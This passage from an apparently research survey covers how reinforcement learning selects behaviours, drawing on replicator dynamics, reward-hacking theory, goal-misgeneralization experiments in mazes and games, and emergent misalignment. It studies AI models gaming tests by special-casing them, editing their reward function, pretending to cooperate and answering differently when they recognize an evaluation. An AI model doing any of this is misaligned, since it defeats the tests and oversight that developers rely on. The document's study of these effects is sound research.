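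Strategic classification also suggests that objectives are hard to leave out of an account of how such data is generated. The recipe that generates the bank's data contains u, the applicants' objective. Likewise, predicting the attempts of a model that anticipates training requires specifying what the model is trying to achieve, and the attempts may not reveal that objective. A model that values correct programs and a model that values being left unchanged could both solve every training task, in which case their records would be identical.

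To tell them apart, a developer would have to intervene, as a bank can by changing its scoring rule and watching which features change. The developer could vary what the model is told about its training and see whether its behaviour changes. But a model that recognizes this comparison as a test can choose its answers accordingly, whereas Perdomo and colleagues assume that using the same model twice produces the same distribution of data.

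## Theory: reward as selection pressure, and whether it produces goals

Training makes behaviours with above-average reward more frequent, whatever led the model to produce them. Alignment researchers call this selection pressure, by analogy with natural selection. The analogy is fairly exact, because one common form of the training update is also an equation from evolutionary theory. The equation gives the rate at which a behaviour should spread, but leaves open whether the resulting model has anything one could call a goal.

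### The multiplicative update

Suppose the developer lets each update move the policy only a little. Write p for the current policy and p′ for the next one, and let p′ maximize

(average of r(y) under p′) − (1/η) × KL(p′‖p),

where η sets the size of the step. This is the KL-penalized objective of Korbak and colleagues with β = 1/η, except that the penalty now measures distance from the current policy instead of the starting policy. The solution therefore has the same form:

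p′(y) = p(y) exp(η r(y)) / Z.

Each update multiplies a behaviour's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. The ratio between two behaviours changes by the same factor every time, so after k updates

odds = starting odds × exp(kη × difference in reward).

For the coding model, special-casing earns 0.2 more reward than solving the task and starts at odds of 1 to 60. At η = 1, each update multiplies those odds by e^0.2, about 1.22. The two are equally likely when e^(0.2k) reaches 60, at k ≈ 20.5, so special-casing overtakes solving at the 21st update.

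| Updates | Solves the task | Special-cases the tests | Gives up | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 1% | 39% | 0.49 |
| 5 | 94.6% | 4.3% | 1.1% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 89.0% | 11.0% | 0.02% | 0.82 |
| 20 | 52.4% | 47.6% | almost never | 0.90 |
| 21 | 47.4% | 52.6% | almost never | 0.91 |
| 30 | 12.9% | 87.1% | almost never | 0.97 |
| 40 | 2.0% | 98.0% | almost never | 1.00 |

Honest solutions become more common at first because the main alternative is giving up, which earns less. By the fifth update the average reward has reached about 0.8, which is what an honest solution earns. After that, honest solutions earn slightly less than average, so they become rarer even though their reward has not changed.

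When η is small, exp(ηr) is close to 1 + ηr and Z is close to 1 + ηr̄, where r̄ is the average reward. The change in probability is then approximately

p′(y) − p(y) ≈ η p(y) (r(y) − r̄).

This is the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, the study of how strategies spread through a population. A strategy's share grows in proportion to the gap between its payoff and the population's average (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019, *Neural Replicator Dynamics*). The equation contains no mutation, so a behaviour with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero.

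The natural policy gradient produces the multiplicative update exactly, at least for a policy with a separate parameter for every action in every situation. This method rescales the ordinary gradient according to how strongly each parameter affects the policy's probabilities. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives its formula. Developers of language models mostly use the ordinary gradient, and the two methods differ greatly for rare behaviours.

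### Rare behaviours under the ordinary gradient

A language model computes a number for each possible output, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes p(y) proportional to exp(z(y)), where z(y) is the logit. The multiplicative update adds η(r(y) − r̄) to each logit, apart from a constant that cancels. The ordinary gradient adds

η p(y) (r(y) − r̄).

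The extra factor p(y) appears because the policy seldom samples a rare behaviour, so training seldom strengthens it. Hennes and colleagues note that raising an already low probability can therefore be very slow.

At the start of the coding example, this rule raises the logit for solving the task by 0.60 × 0.31 ≈ 0.19 and the logit for special-casing by 0.01 × 0.51 ≈ 0.005. Solving gains about 36 times as much, despite its lower reward. If one follows the rule exactly at η = 1, special-casing sinks below 0.1% and begins to recover only after about 1,900 updates. It overtakes solving after roughly 7,500 updates, compared with 21 under the multiplicative rule. (These figures come from treating training as continuous, with unlimited attempts per update.)

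The same conflict appears in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* (2026), a set of simulations by the alignment research group Geodesic. An honest attempt succeeds on 80% of tasks and a hack always succeeds, so the average rewards are again 0.8 and 1. When hacking starts out rare, the simulated policy first learns to solve the tasks honestly, then turns to hacking with enough further training. When the simulation draws a small number of attempts per update instead of using the exact average, some runs sample the hack early and learn it much sooner. A developer who inspects the model while it looks honest can't tell from its behaviour whether it will later turn to hacking.

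The learning rules used in practice also affect when special-casing takes over, and the timing can vary greatly between them even with the same tasks, rewards and starting policy. GRPO, for example, divides each score by the spread of rewards within the group, so a small advantage counts for more when the other attempts all score alike. In the earlier group of seven honest solutions and one special-cased program, this division multiplies the special-cased program's lead by about 15.

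The extra factor also makes a settled policy slow to change. Hennes and colleagues had a learner play a matching game against an opponent who chose heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails after that. The learner could also forfeit, which always lost. Compared with the best fixed choice, the multiplicative rule had a shortfall that stayed constant however long the game lasted, while the softmax gradient's shortfall grew in proportion to the game's length. The coding model would have a similar problem if the developer repaired the faulty tests only after special-casing had taken over, because honest solutions would be rare by then.

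### Over-optimization

In the table of updates, the average reward rises throughout, but the share of correct programs peaks at the fifth update and then collapses. Researchers call this over-optimization, which means improving a measurable proxy until the thing it stands for gets worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues looked for formulas for over-optimization when the proxy is a learned reward model.

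In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy is safe to optimize. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies such that the proxy ranks one above the other and the true reward ranks them the opposite way. In their example, a person wants a robot to clean the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen and cares about each equally. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, so the proxy is hackable. Rewarding the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because cleaning one room never earns more than cleaning two.

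Such safe proxies are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every policy is allowed, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies as the true reward does or one of the two reward functions is indifferent between all policies. Other exceptions exist when there are only finitely many policies to choose from. They suggest that learned reward functions may be best viewed as "auxiliaries to policy learning, rather than specifications that should be optimized". Their paper is about the theory of reward functions, so this is a substantial concession to the view that the training data is the specification.

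They add that their definition is conservative. A proxy counts as hackable if the two rewards disagree on any pair of policies, even if training would never move from one policy to the other. Whether the flaw does harm depends on how far selection goes. Unit tests with wrong expected outputs are a hackable proxy for correct programs, yet stopping after five updates would have left a model that solves 94.6% of its tasks.

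### Selection among dispositions

Rewards fall on behaviour, but what persists after training is whatever in the model produced the behaviour. To study this, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, treat a model as a mixture of fixed policies, each with its own way of responding to each kind of input. Training changes only the weights wᵢ with which the model draws on them. They prove two results for the ordinary gradient with unlimited attempts:

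- The weight of every component with less than the highest average reward on the training tasks goes to zero.
- If two components tie for the highest reward, the one that started out more common gains on the other throughout training.

The second result holds because the logarithm of the ratio wᵢ/wⱼ changes at the rate (wᵢ − wⱼ)(r* − r̄), where r* is the top reward. This rate is positive as long as wᵢ is larger than wⱼ and some component with a lower reward remains. So the ordinary gradient magnifies a difference in weight between components with equal rewards, whereas the multiplicative update would keep their ratio fixed by multiplying both weights by the same factor.

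Barzdukas and colleagues then built such a mixture in a small language model, Google's Gemma 3 1B. They fine-tuned it to answer multiple-choice questions as "Alice" about half the time and as "Bob" the other half. Alice answers correctly when a question is labelled A and refuses when it is labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. The questions are otherwise the same. Reinforcement learning on A-questions alone, with reward for correct answers, made the model answer as Alice nearly every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A-questions and fell from 40% to zero on B-questions. The researchers say the setup is deliberately artificial, but it shows that the examples that shaped the starting policy can determine how the model behaves on B-questions.

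Geodesic applies the same mathematics to motives. In its simulation, an aligned and a misaligned way of thinking succeed equally often on the training tasks and differ only on others. Runs that began with different proportions of the two looked identical throughout training, and whichever was more common at the start took over. But if a policy that only pretends to be cooperative occasionally slips and loses reward, the aligned way of thinking earns more and could spread from a much smaller initial share.

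### The claim that reward is not the goal

Turner made the best-known argument against inferring an agent's goals from its reward function in *Reward is not the optimization target*. The essay's central claim is that policy-gradient-style training will not normally produce an agent that cares mainly about reward. Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Someone eating pizza with friends would be a reward optimizer if they would rather have the brain's reward signal than the pizza.

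This is because each update strengthens the computations that were active when the reward arrived. In his example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's computations at that moment concern rubbish and bins, so the update strengthens those. Even if the robot later works out that the button causes the updates, it has no motive to seize the button, because training never strengthened any thoughts about it. A reward optimizer would most likely arise from an agent that already acts on thoughts about reward, which training then reinforces.

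Turner anticipated the objection that training selects agents for high reward. He replied that training selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward, such as reaching the goal. Evolution selected organisms for reproductive success without producing organisms that pursue it above all. In the mixture model, a robot that wants clean floors and a robot that wants button presses both earn the highest reward, so reward doesn't favor either one and their starting frequencies matter.

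In his view, theorems that guarantee convergence to the highest-reward policy don't settle the matter either, because they assume an agent that tries everything. A person whose learning algorithm met that condition would eventually travel across the world for cocaine if it were rewarding enough.

Several replies dispute that there is a tie. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expects that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to earn more reward by choosing actions because they lead to reward than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent will select for reward-seeking over time. Lukas Finnveden adds that if humans rate the answers, an AI can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer will get the highest rating, and these small gaps add up. The coding model's faulty tests create such a gap, because a programmer who cares about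 the tests earns 0.2 more reward than one who cares about the program.

Steve Byrnes, another researcher, agreed with a weaker version of Turner's conclusion, that an agent won't necessarily try to maximize reward. In the early examples, reward and task completion go together, so the agent may come to want either one, or both. If it comes to want to complete the task, it may not later explore enough to learn that wanting reward would get it more reward. Some pressures in training, such as a preference for simpler policies, may also favour an agent that gets slightly less reward. Ngo agreed that agents may acquire other goals well before training converges.

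Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on inner alignment, objected that its account of deceptive models already assumed that reward only reinforces computations the model has, and that whether to call reward an objective is a matter of terminology. Turner disputed that the paper made the point about reinforcement, though he accepted that its co-authors had understood it implicitly. He added that some people who called the point obvious still made mistakes about it.

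The hardest case for Turner is a system that plans explicitly. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, trains a network to estimate how good a position is and then searches ahead through possible moves. A critic of Turner argued that AlphaZero does optimize its reward. The longer it searches, the more of its estimates it replaces with real outcomes, until only wins and losses count. Such programs are known for giving up pieces or territory when that makes a win more certain, because their reward doesn't depend on the margin.

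Turner answered that the search relies largely on the network's estimates, so the system may pursue something that correlated with reward in the past. He conceded that he would call reward the target if the system worked mainly by searching on the reward signal directly. The critic seems to be right about a board game, where the program has the exact rules and a long enough search reaches the end of the game. A language model trained by policy gradient has no built-in search of this kind, so the example narrows the claim but doesn't refute it for such models.

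### What Turner later revised

After language models began gaming their tests, people asked Turner whether he had been wrong. He replied that "reward hacking" covers two things. One is optimizing the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the reward function so that it always returns the maximum. The other is specification gaming, which means finding an unintended solution that scores well. Special-casing the tests is specification gaming, and he says almost everything observed so far is too. He cites an Anthropic experiment that nudged a model step by step towards editing its own reward function. The model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

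He also warns against reading too much into a model's written reasoning. When a model writes that it should do something to get a higher reward, it might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating what pretraining text says about AI systems, or seeking the reward as a means to something else. Only a model that values reward for its own sake would contradict his essay.

Turner has withdrawn his 2022 argument that a goal of seeking reward would have to form early in training, when an agent knows nothing about reward. His analogy was that people come to value their friends long before they learn about dopamine. But a language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did, partly because a model might learn from its pretraining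 text the stereotype that clever AIs always chase reward.

He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer. To prove him wrong, a published result would have to show a model that, in more than 70% of cases across varied tasks, gives up completing the task when it can get more reward that way. The behaviour would have to come from standard training rather than from instructions or demonstrations, and the model would have to try to influence the reward signal itself. He treats the cause as a separate prediction. Even if such a model appeared, researchers would still have to show that it had learned the behaviour through reinforcement learning and was not imitating AIs it had read about, for example by getting the same result with a model whose pretraining data contained nothing about AI.

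These predictions are testable, but the criterion is strict. A coding model that habitually works out how its grader operates and writes special cases to suit it would not meet the criterion, because it never touches the reward signal. Christiano was concerned about such models, so Turner could win his bet without settling their disagreement.

### A toy model of reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay, asks when training would favour reasoning about reward over habits that happen to score well. It defines a reward-seeker as a model that habitually reasons about wanting reward, in many kinds of task, and acts accordingly. This is looser than Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. A reward-seeker may want reward for its own sake or for some further purpose, and it may behave well after release.

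The model sorts every attempt into one of two classes, with or without reward-seeking reasoning. For each training environment, meaning a kind of task, it uses these quantities:

- **Propensity**, p, is the probability that an attempt involves reward-seeking reasoning.
- **Skill** is the average reward of attempts in each class. The essay calls the skill of attempts without such reasoning local, because it consists of habits suited to one environment. The skill gap is the reward-seeking skill minus the local skill.
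- **Learnability** is how fast each skill improves with practice.
- **Transfer** is how much a change in one environment carries over to another.

The average reward in an environment is p × (reward-seeking skill) + (1 − p) × (local skill), where p is the model's propensity to seek reward. This propensity rises while reward-seeking skill exceeds local skill, much as in the replicator equation. Both skills can improve until they earn full reward, and each improves in proportion to how often the model uses it. Local skill gets nearly all the practice at first, so it has time to close the gap. Local skill can include special-casing, since a model may special-case the tests out of habit, without thinking about the grader.

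In a single environment, reward-seeking can take over if it starts with an advantage that local skills are slow to close, or if it improves fast enough to overcome an early disadvantage. Adding environments helps reward-seeking when its reasoning transfers between them and local skills don't, because every environment strengthens the same general habit while each local skill has to be learned separately. Turner mentioned this possibility in 2022, adding that a broad set of tasks selects just as strongly for simply doing the rewarded activities.

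Suppose, using invented numbers, that one attempt in 1,000 involves reward-seeking, that reward-seeking earns 0.2 more, and that local skill needs 50 updates to catch up. If p is the proportion of attempts that involve reward-seeking, then under the ordinary gradient 1/p falls by about 0.2 at each update while p is small. In one environment it would fall from 1,000 to 990, and reward-seeking would remain negligible. Now suppose that each environment's updates also strengthen reward-seeking in every other environment, by a tenth as much. With about 1,000 environments, reward-seeking would reach half of all attempts before its advantage ran out. If it started at one attempt in 10,000, this would take about 10,000 environments.

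The simulations in *Physics of RL* show the same kind of relationship. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to take over, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. This also held when environments differed in their starting skills and in how similar they were to each other, provided that reward-seeking was advantageous on average and transferred at least as well as local skill.

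The essay's author calls some of the assumptions unrealistic, including the sorting of attempts into two classes and the assumption that getting better at a task in one way doesn't help with the other. An AI model wrote the code for the simulations. The author also adjusted the scale of each simulated set of environments to keep the computation manageable, so only the slopes of the lines are meaningful, not the absolute numbers of environments. Nobody has yet checked the essay's model against real training. The author proposes doing so with small language models in which researchers can set the skill gap and measure the transfer.

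Readers raised two further problems. The model ignores how hard skills are to learn, although one general habit might be much easier to learn than thousands of local ones. Diverse training might also favour general skills unrelated to reward, such as arithmetic, instead of reward-seeking. The second problem is more serious because the model has only two classes and groups every general skill other than reward-seeking with the local habits. The model shows that diversity can favour reasoning that transfers, and reasoning about reward is one of several candidates.

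### Predicting the direction of selection

Once training has finished, one can describe selection entirely as a change in the data. The replicator equation requires only the frequency and reward of each behaviour that occurred, and the scored data contain both. The data can also support some forecasts. An engineer with the coding model's first batch, which had three scores of 0.8, 1.0 and 0, could predict the crossover at the 21st multiplicative update without looking at the unit tests, because the batch already contained every behaviour that matters.

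As with reward functions A and B, which differed only in their score for special-casing, the forecast fails for behaviours that have not yet appeared. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested this with agents that had to learn to switch to a new action after their own failures. Whether GRPO taught them to switch depended mainly on the expected number of groups of attempts containing a success with the new action, which a developer can estimate before training. When this number was well below a threshold, training only reinforced what the model already tended to do. When it was well above, the agents discovered the action and used it widely. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance. A formula fitted to thirteen training recipes predicted the results of recipes that lay between them but failed for lower learning rates and new model sizes, so the threshold is not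 universal.

To estimate that number, the developer needs the starting policy and a rule for what counts as success. If the coding model's first 1,000 attempts are divided into groups of eight, about ten groups should contain a special-cased program. If the starting policy special-cased one program in 100,000, the expected number of such groups would be about 0.01.

Sometimes the starting policy alone predicts most of the change. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning on board puzzles had merely sharpened the policy, meaning that each move's new probability was its old one raised to a power above 1 and then rescaled. The multiplicative update would produce this result if the reward were the logarithm of the model's starting probability, so that training rewarded the model for choosing moves to which it already gave a high probability.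 On average, the policy did sharpen in this way. But on some hard puzzles, training raised the probability of a correct move that had started out very unlikely, and only the reward explains that increase.

Predicting which behaviours training will select therefore requires knowing the reward function, the starting policy and the learning rule. When behaviours earn the same reward, the reward function does not help predict which one will be selected. In the coding example, even someone who knew all the settings could not tell whether the trained model special-cases out of habit or because it expects a grader, since the program earns 1.0 either way.

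## Experiments with small agents

The coding model and its probabilities are hypothetical. Researchers can measure the effects it illustrates by training small agents in video games and mazes, because they write the reward function, generate every level and can repeat a run with one thing changed. They can also give two learners exactly the same data, which is the most direct test of the claim that the data determine the result.

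### Two learners with the same data

In a 1963 psychology experiment, Held and Hein coupled two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled where they went. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney recreated this arrangement with pairs of agents playing Atari games.

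An active agent plays a game and learns from its own experience. A passive agent learns only from the active agent's experience and plays only when the researchers test it. Both receive the same batches in the same order and have the same network architecture and learning rule. Only their random initial weights differ. Both choose moves using the values they estimate by Q-learning, apart from occasional random moves.

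Ostrovski and colleagues ran such pairs on 57 games, for 200 million steps each. The passive agents generally failed to learn to play well, even though their partners did so from the same data. After 100 million steps, the two agents in a pair preferred different moves in more than 75% of situations on average. In about 12 of the games, the passive agent also overestimated the value of some moves by a growing margin.

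The recorded data and the scored data were identical for both agents, so no one could have predicted the difference from the data. The passive agent's different starting parameters were enough to spoil the result.

Ostrovski and colleagues tested three explanations:

- **The learner's own labels.** In Q-learning, part of each label comes from the learner's current estimates, so the two agents were not training on the same labels. When the researchers gave the passive agent its partner's labels, its overestimates disappeared, but the gap in performance shrank only a little. The passive agent still failed in all but the easiest games, such as Pong.
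- **Missing actions.** The active agent rarely tries moves it considers bad, so the data contain little about them. When it made more random moves, its passive partner came closer to its level. Randomness in the game itself, which sometimes repeated the previous move, didn't help, because it added no new moves to the data.
- **Extrapolation by the network.** A network has to assign a value to every move, including moves it has hardly seen, and it guesses from similar cases. When the passive agent shared its partner's lower layers and trained only the final one, it played as well as its partner.

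The researchers concluded that the failure comes mainly from the combination of missing actions and extrapolation, and that the learner's own labels only amplify it. Extra updates on the same data made the passive agents worse, so too little training wasn't the cause.

A stricter version of the experiment removed even the difference in initial weights. The researchers trained an agent, copied it, and froze the original, which then generated the copy's training data. The copy began as a strong player, but its play soon collapsed in all but the easiest games. It collapsed even when the researchers replaced Q-learning with supervised regression on the returns that the frozen agent had received. The copy predicted those returns accurately, but this didn't keep its behaviour stable, because it overestimated some rarely tried moves, and one overestimate is enough to send a player into situations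 the data don't cover.

The passive agents closed much of the gap when 10 to 20% of their training data came from their own play, and closed it completely when half did. An agent that learns from its own play will try a move it overestimates, see the poor result and correct the estimate. A passive agent never gets this correction because its training data doesn't include the results of its own moves.

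A defender of the data-as-specification view could say that both agents were generalizing from data that did not determine the value of untried moves, much as the cow photographs did not determine whether the grass mattered. That seems right, but it means that the usefulness of data depends on which mistakes a particular learner tends to make. Someone who knew the data-generating process could have predicted trouble, because the process includes the policy that collected the data, but could not have predicted the size of the gap.

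The result may carry over only weakly to language models, because Q-learning compares its estimates for moves it hasn't tried, while the policy gradient adjusts the probabilities of attempts that occurred. The return-conditioned networks described earlier also learned well from fixed recordings when the recordings included expert runs. Ostrovski and colleagues suggest, as a working conjecture, that reinforcement learning with neural networks is unstable on almost any fixed distribution of data.

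### The coin at the end of the level

In the tandem experiments, data that was sufficient for one learner was insufficient for another. Data can also be enough to produce a highly skilled agent without determining what it will use its skills for. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this problem, called goal misgeneralization.

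Their best-known example is CoinRun, a platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns a reward. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably across many different generated levels. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

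A success rate alone would not show whether an agent was pursuing the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), which repeated an earlier experiment, an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin 59.13% of the time. A baseline agent, used to check how often a player gets the coin in passing, collected it 55.50% of the time. The trained agent's small advantage could come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

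During training, the agent would have earned the same reward whether its goal was "get the coin", "go to the wall" or "move right". To find out which of the last two it had learned, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. The agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward and guides the training of the policy, gave its highest values just before the wall. The presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those values. So the policy had learned to go right and the critic had learned to value the wall, although the reward was for getting the coin.

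Langosco and colleagues made talk of an agent's goal more precise by comparing two explanations of its trajectory. One is a mixture of agents, each pursuing some reward function, and the other is a mixture of devices, which are fixed policies with no objective. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment but the agent mixture explains its behaviour better. In a small grid where the researchers could compute everything, a policy that headed for the old goal position had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. A policy that had memorized a route and got stuck when its starting point moved had a probability of about 0.07. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

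No one could have predicted from the recorded or scored data which of the three behaviours would appear, because all three fitted every level. The reward function would not have helped either, because it rewards reaching the coin wherever it is. By Shah's feedback-based test, this is an inner failure because every reward in training was correct. Predicting it requires knowing what the network learns most easily, which is part of the data-generating process but hard to determine in advance. Langosco and colleagues expected that networks would tend to learn stand-ins that are simpler than the intended goal or that give more frequent feedback.

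Agents generalized much better when the coin was in a random place in just 2% of training levels. An agent that ignores the coin would miss the reward in only about 0.9% of all levels, assuming it still gets the coin in about 55% of the randomized ones, as in the later repetition. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a related result in which an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of each level went on to find coins placed anywhere.

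The researchers changed what the agent pursued by removing an ambiguity from the levels, without touching the reward function. This supports the view that the data specify the behaviour. However, they had to know which ambiguity to remove, because the variety of obstacles in CoinRun had not helped. In one of their mazes, the agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow line placed at random, so it could not rely on position. When it later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. A developer who wanted it to pursue lines would have needed another kind of variety in the training levels, such as lines of different colours.

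### One goal after another

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, systematically studied choices like the one between the gem and the line. They also studied training in several stages, where the policy begins each later stage with behaviour learned in earlier ones.

The researchers trained agents to cross small mazes, seen as images, and reach an object with a certain colour and shape. The reward was 1 for reaching the object and -0.1 for every other step. They trained one agent on each of twelve possible objects, such as a red cross or a blue diamond, and then trained copies of every agent on each of eight red or black objects. Including runs with a distracting second object that had no effect on the reward, they had 298 agents. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, some with colours or shapes it had never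 seen, and recorded which it reached first. They tried all 276 pairs, 100 times each.

The agents were fairly consistent in choosing between two unfamiliar objects, even though the training rewards did not specify how to choose. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give every object a single score for each agent. These scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the clear cases among the remaining pairs.

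Shape usually mattered more than colour, as earlier research on this type of image network would suggest, but this depended on the particular features. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects to diamonds.

Agents also kept preferences from earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger, and its preference for the new feature grew less than it otherwise would have. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than one trained only on the red cross.

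Brown and Young explain these effects with a model they call latent policy gradients. An object's value v is the sum of the values of its features, and the probability that the agent reaches the object, rather than nothing, is

e^v / (1 + e^v).

Training raises the sum of this probability and τ times its entropy. The entropy term represents how imperfectly agents pursue their goals. The gradient contains the factor 1 − τv, so learning stops when v reaches 1/τ. Until then, both features of the goal gain value.

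Suppose, to simplify, that learning stops at a value of 1 and that all features gain value equally fast.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In the third row, the red cross is already worth 0.5 when the second stage begins, because it is red. Training adds the remaining 0.5, split equally between red and cross. The diamond keeps its value because nothing in the second stage lowers it. If both agents later choose between a blue diamond and a blue cross, they prefer different ones, although they trained on the same two goals.

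The full model lets features gain value at different speeds and training on one feature affect the value of others. The fitted speeds were about 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds, which agrees with the preferences of the agents trained on the red cross and the red diamond.

Brown and Young measured the model's error by the KL divergence between its predictions and the agents' actual choices. The error was 0.368 for a baseline that gave every outcome equal odds, 0.151 for the full model, 0.153 for a version given all the goals but not their order, and 0.204 for a version given only the last training stage. When they fitted each version only to agents with one stage of training and used it to predict the choices of agents with two, the errors were 0.185 for the full model, 0.202 without the order and 0.264 with only the last stage. Order can therefore matter a great deal for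 a particular pair of goals but accounts for little of the variation overall.

Nobody could have predicted the lasting preference for blue diamonds from the second-stage data alone. Second-stage mazes without a distractor contained only the new goal. The preference came from the starting policy, so a developer who treats the latest training data as the specification will miss it. The scored data from both stages contain the necessary information, but the predictive model used no trajectories, only the list of goals and distractors and 57 numbers fitted to the behaviour of other agents. It predicted the preferred object in 79 to 88% of clear cases, depending on how one counts attempts that reached neither object.

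These results give some support to both sides. The whole training history matters, consistent with the data-as-specification view, but describing each stage by its goal was enough to predict most of the agents' choices. It is unknown how far this extends beyond mazes. Every agent used the same architecture and learning algorithm, each training sequence was run only once, and the assumption that features add up suits objects made of a colour and a shape.

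### Simple policies that come first

In CoinRun's training levels, the coin was always at the end of the level. Elliott and colleagues tested a case in which the training levels do separate the intended goal from a simpler one, and tracked the agent's behavior during training. Their theory concerns the regret landscape.

A policy's regret is how far its average return falls short of the best achievable. Regret can be pictured as the height of a landscape in which each point is one setting of the network's parameters. Training adjusts the parameters to reach low ground. Some low areas are broad, so many nearby settings work about equally well, while others are so narrow that most small changes ruin the policy. Policies in broad areas count as simple because their parameters don't have to be set as precisely.

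The local learning coefficient λ measures how quickly the volume of acceptable parameter settings shrinks as the limit on regret tightens. If a setting is acceptable when its regret is within ε of the lowest nearby value, the volume shrinks roughly as ε to the power λ. Making ε 10% smaller leaves about 5% of the volume when λ is 28, and about two millionths of it when λ is 126.

Elliott and colleagues proved that the earlier formula for an idealized Bayesian learner, n × loss + λ × log n, also applies to reinforcement learning if n counts trajectories and regret replaces the loss. The proof again covers Bayesian learning, not gradient descent. For example, if one policy has a λ of 28 and another has a λ of 126 but 0.1 less regret (the 0.1 is a made-up figure), the learner keeps the simpler policy, despite its higher regret, until it has seen about 8,900 trajectories.

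The researchers looked for this pattern in a maze where a mouse has to find cheese in an open 11-by-11 grid. In 60% of training episodes the cheese could be anywhere, and in the rest it was in the top-left corner. The agent learned by a plain policy gradient from its own fresh attempts, so the training was on-policy, unlike in the Atari experiments. The grid has only 14,520 possible arrangements of mouse and cheese, so they could calculate the regret exactly.

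Training typically went through three long, stable stages with rapid transitions between them. The table gives the average complexity over 25 agents.

| Stage | What the mouse does | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| Corner | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it can | 126 |
| Cheese | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 |

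At each transition the regret dropped sharply and the estimated complexity rose, as the theory predicted. If the researchers had stopped training in the corner stage, the mouse would have seemed to be seeking the corner, even though every reward had been correct and the cheese was often elsewhere.

The reward function alone correctly predicts where these runs ended, since the best policy goes straight to the cheese, but it gives no hint of the corner stage. The scored data included rewards for cheese outside the corner, so they don't explain the mouse's behaviour either unless one adds the learner's preference for simple policies. The settings of the data-generating process did predict the timing. The researchers varied the share of episodes with randomly placed cheese, α, and the discount factor γ. Where the corner stage occurred, the number of updates needed to move from drifting to the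 corner stage was close to

−180 + 688α + 15/(1 − γ),

with an error of at most 9.1%. For α = 0.6 this gives about 990 updates at γ = 0.98 and 740 at γ = 0.97. A lower γ makes slow routes more costly, which gives the mouse more reason to stop drifting. At γ = 0.99, with α at 0.6 or 0.7, the mouse skipped the corner stage and went directly from drifting to the cheese. The formula describes runs that had already happened, so a developer facing a new task would have to do the experiments first.

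Simplicity might not be the only reason for the long stages. A mouse that moves only up and left will never reach cheese below it or to its right. Those attempts get no reward, and in a plain policy gradient without a baseline, an attempt with zero reward has no effect on the parameters. The drifting mouse therefore gets almost no data showing that it should sometimes go down or right. A rise in complexity at each transition doesn't rule out this exploration problem. Training the same network on attempts from a mouse that wanders everywhere would help separate the effects of simplicity and poor exploration.

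The network also kept changing after the mouse had learned to go straight to the cheese. The mouse's behaviour and regret barely changed, but the network's estimated complexity gradually fell in every run. The attempts and their scores would have looked much the same at the start and end of this stage, so someone monitoring only those would have missed the change in the network.

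## Experiments with language models

The small agents saw only mazes and game screens. A language model reads text, which can include instructions, a description of the grading and its own reasoning. Researchers can therefore train a model on the same answers with the same scores and change only the surrounding text. In several experiments this greatly changed what the model learned, so it matters whether the prompt and the model's reasoning count as part of the specification.

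### Reward hacking that spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on programs with security holes that no user had asked for. The fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

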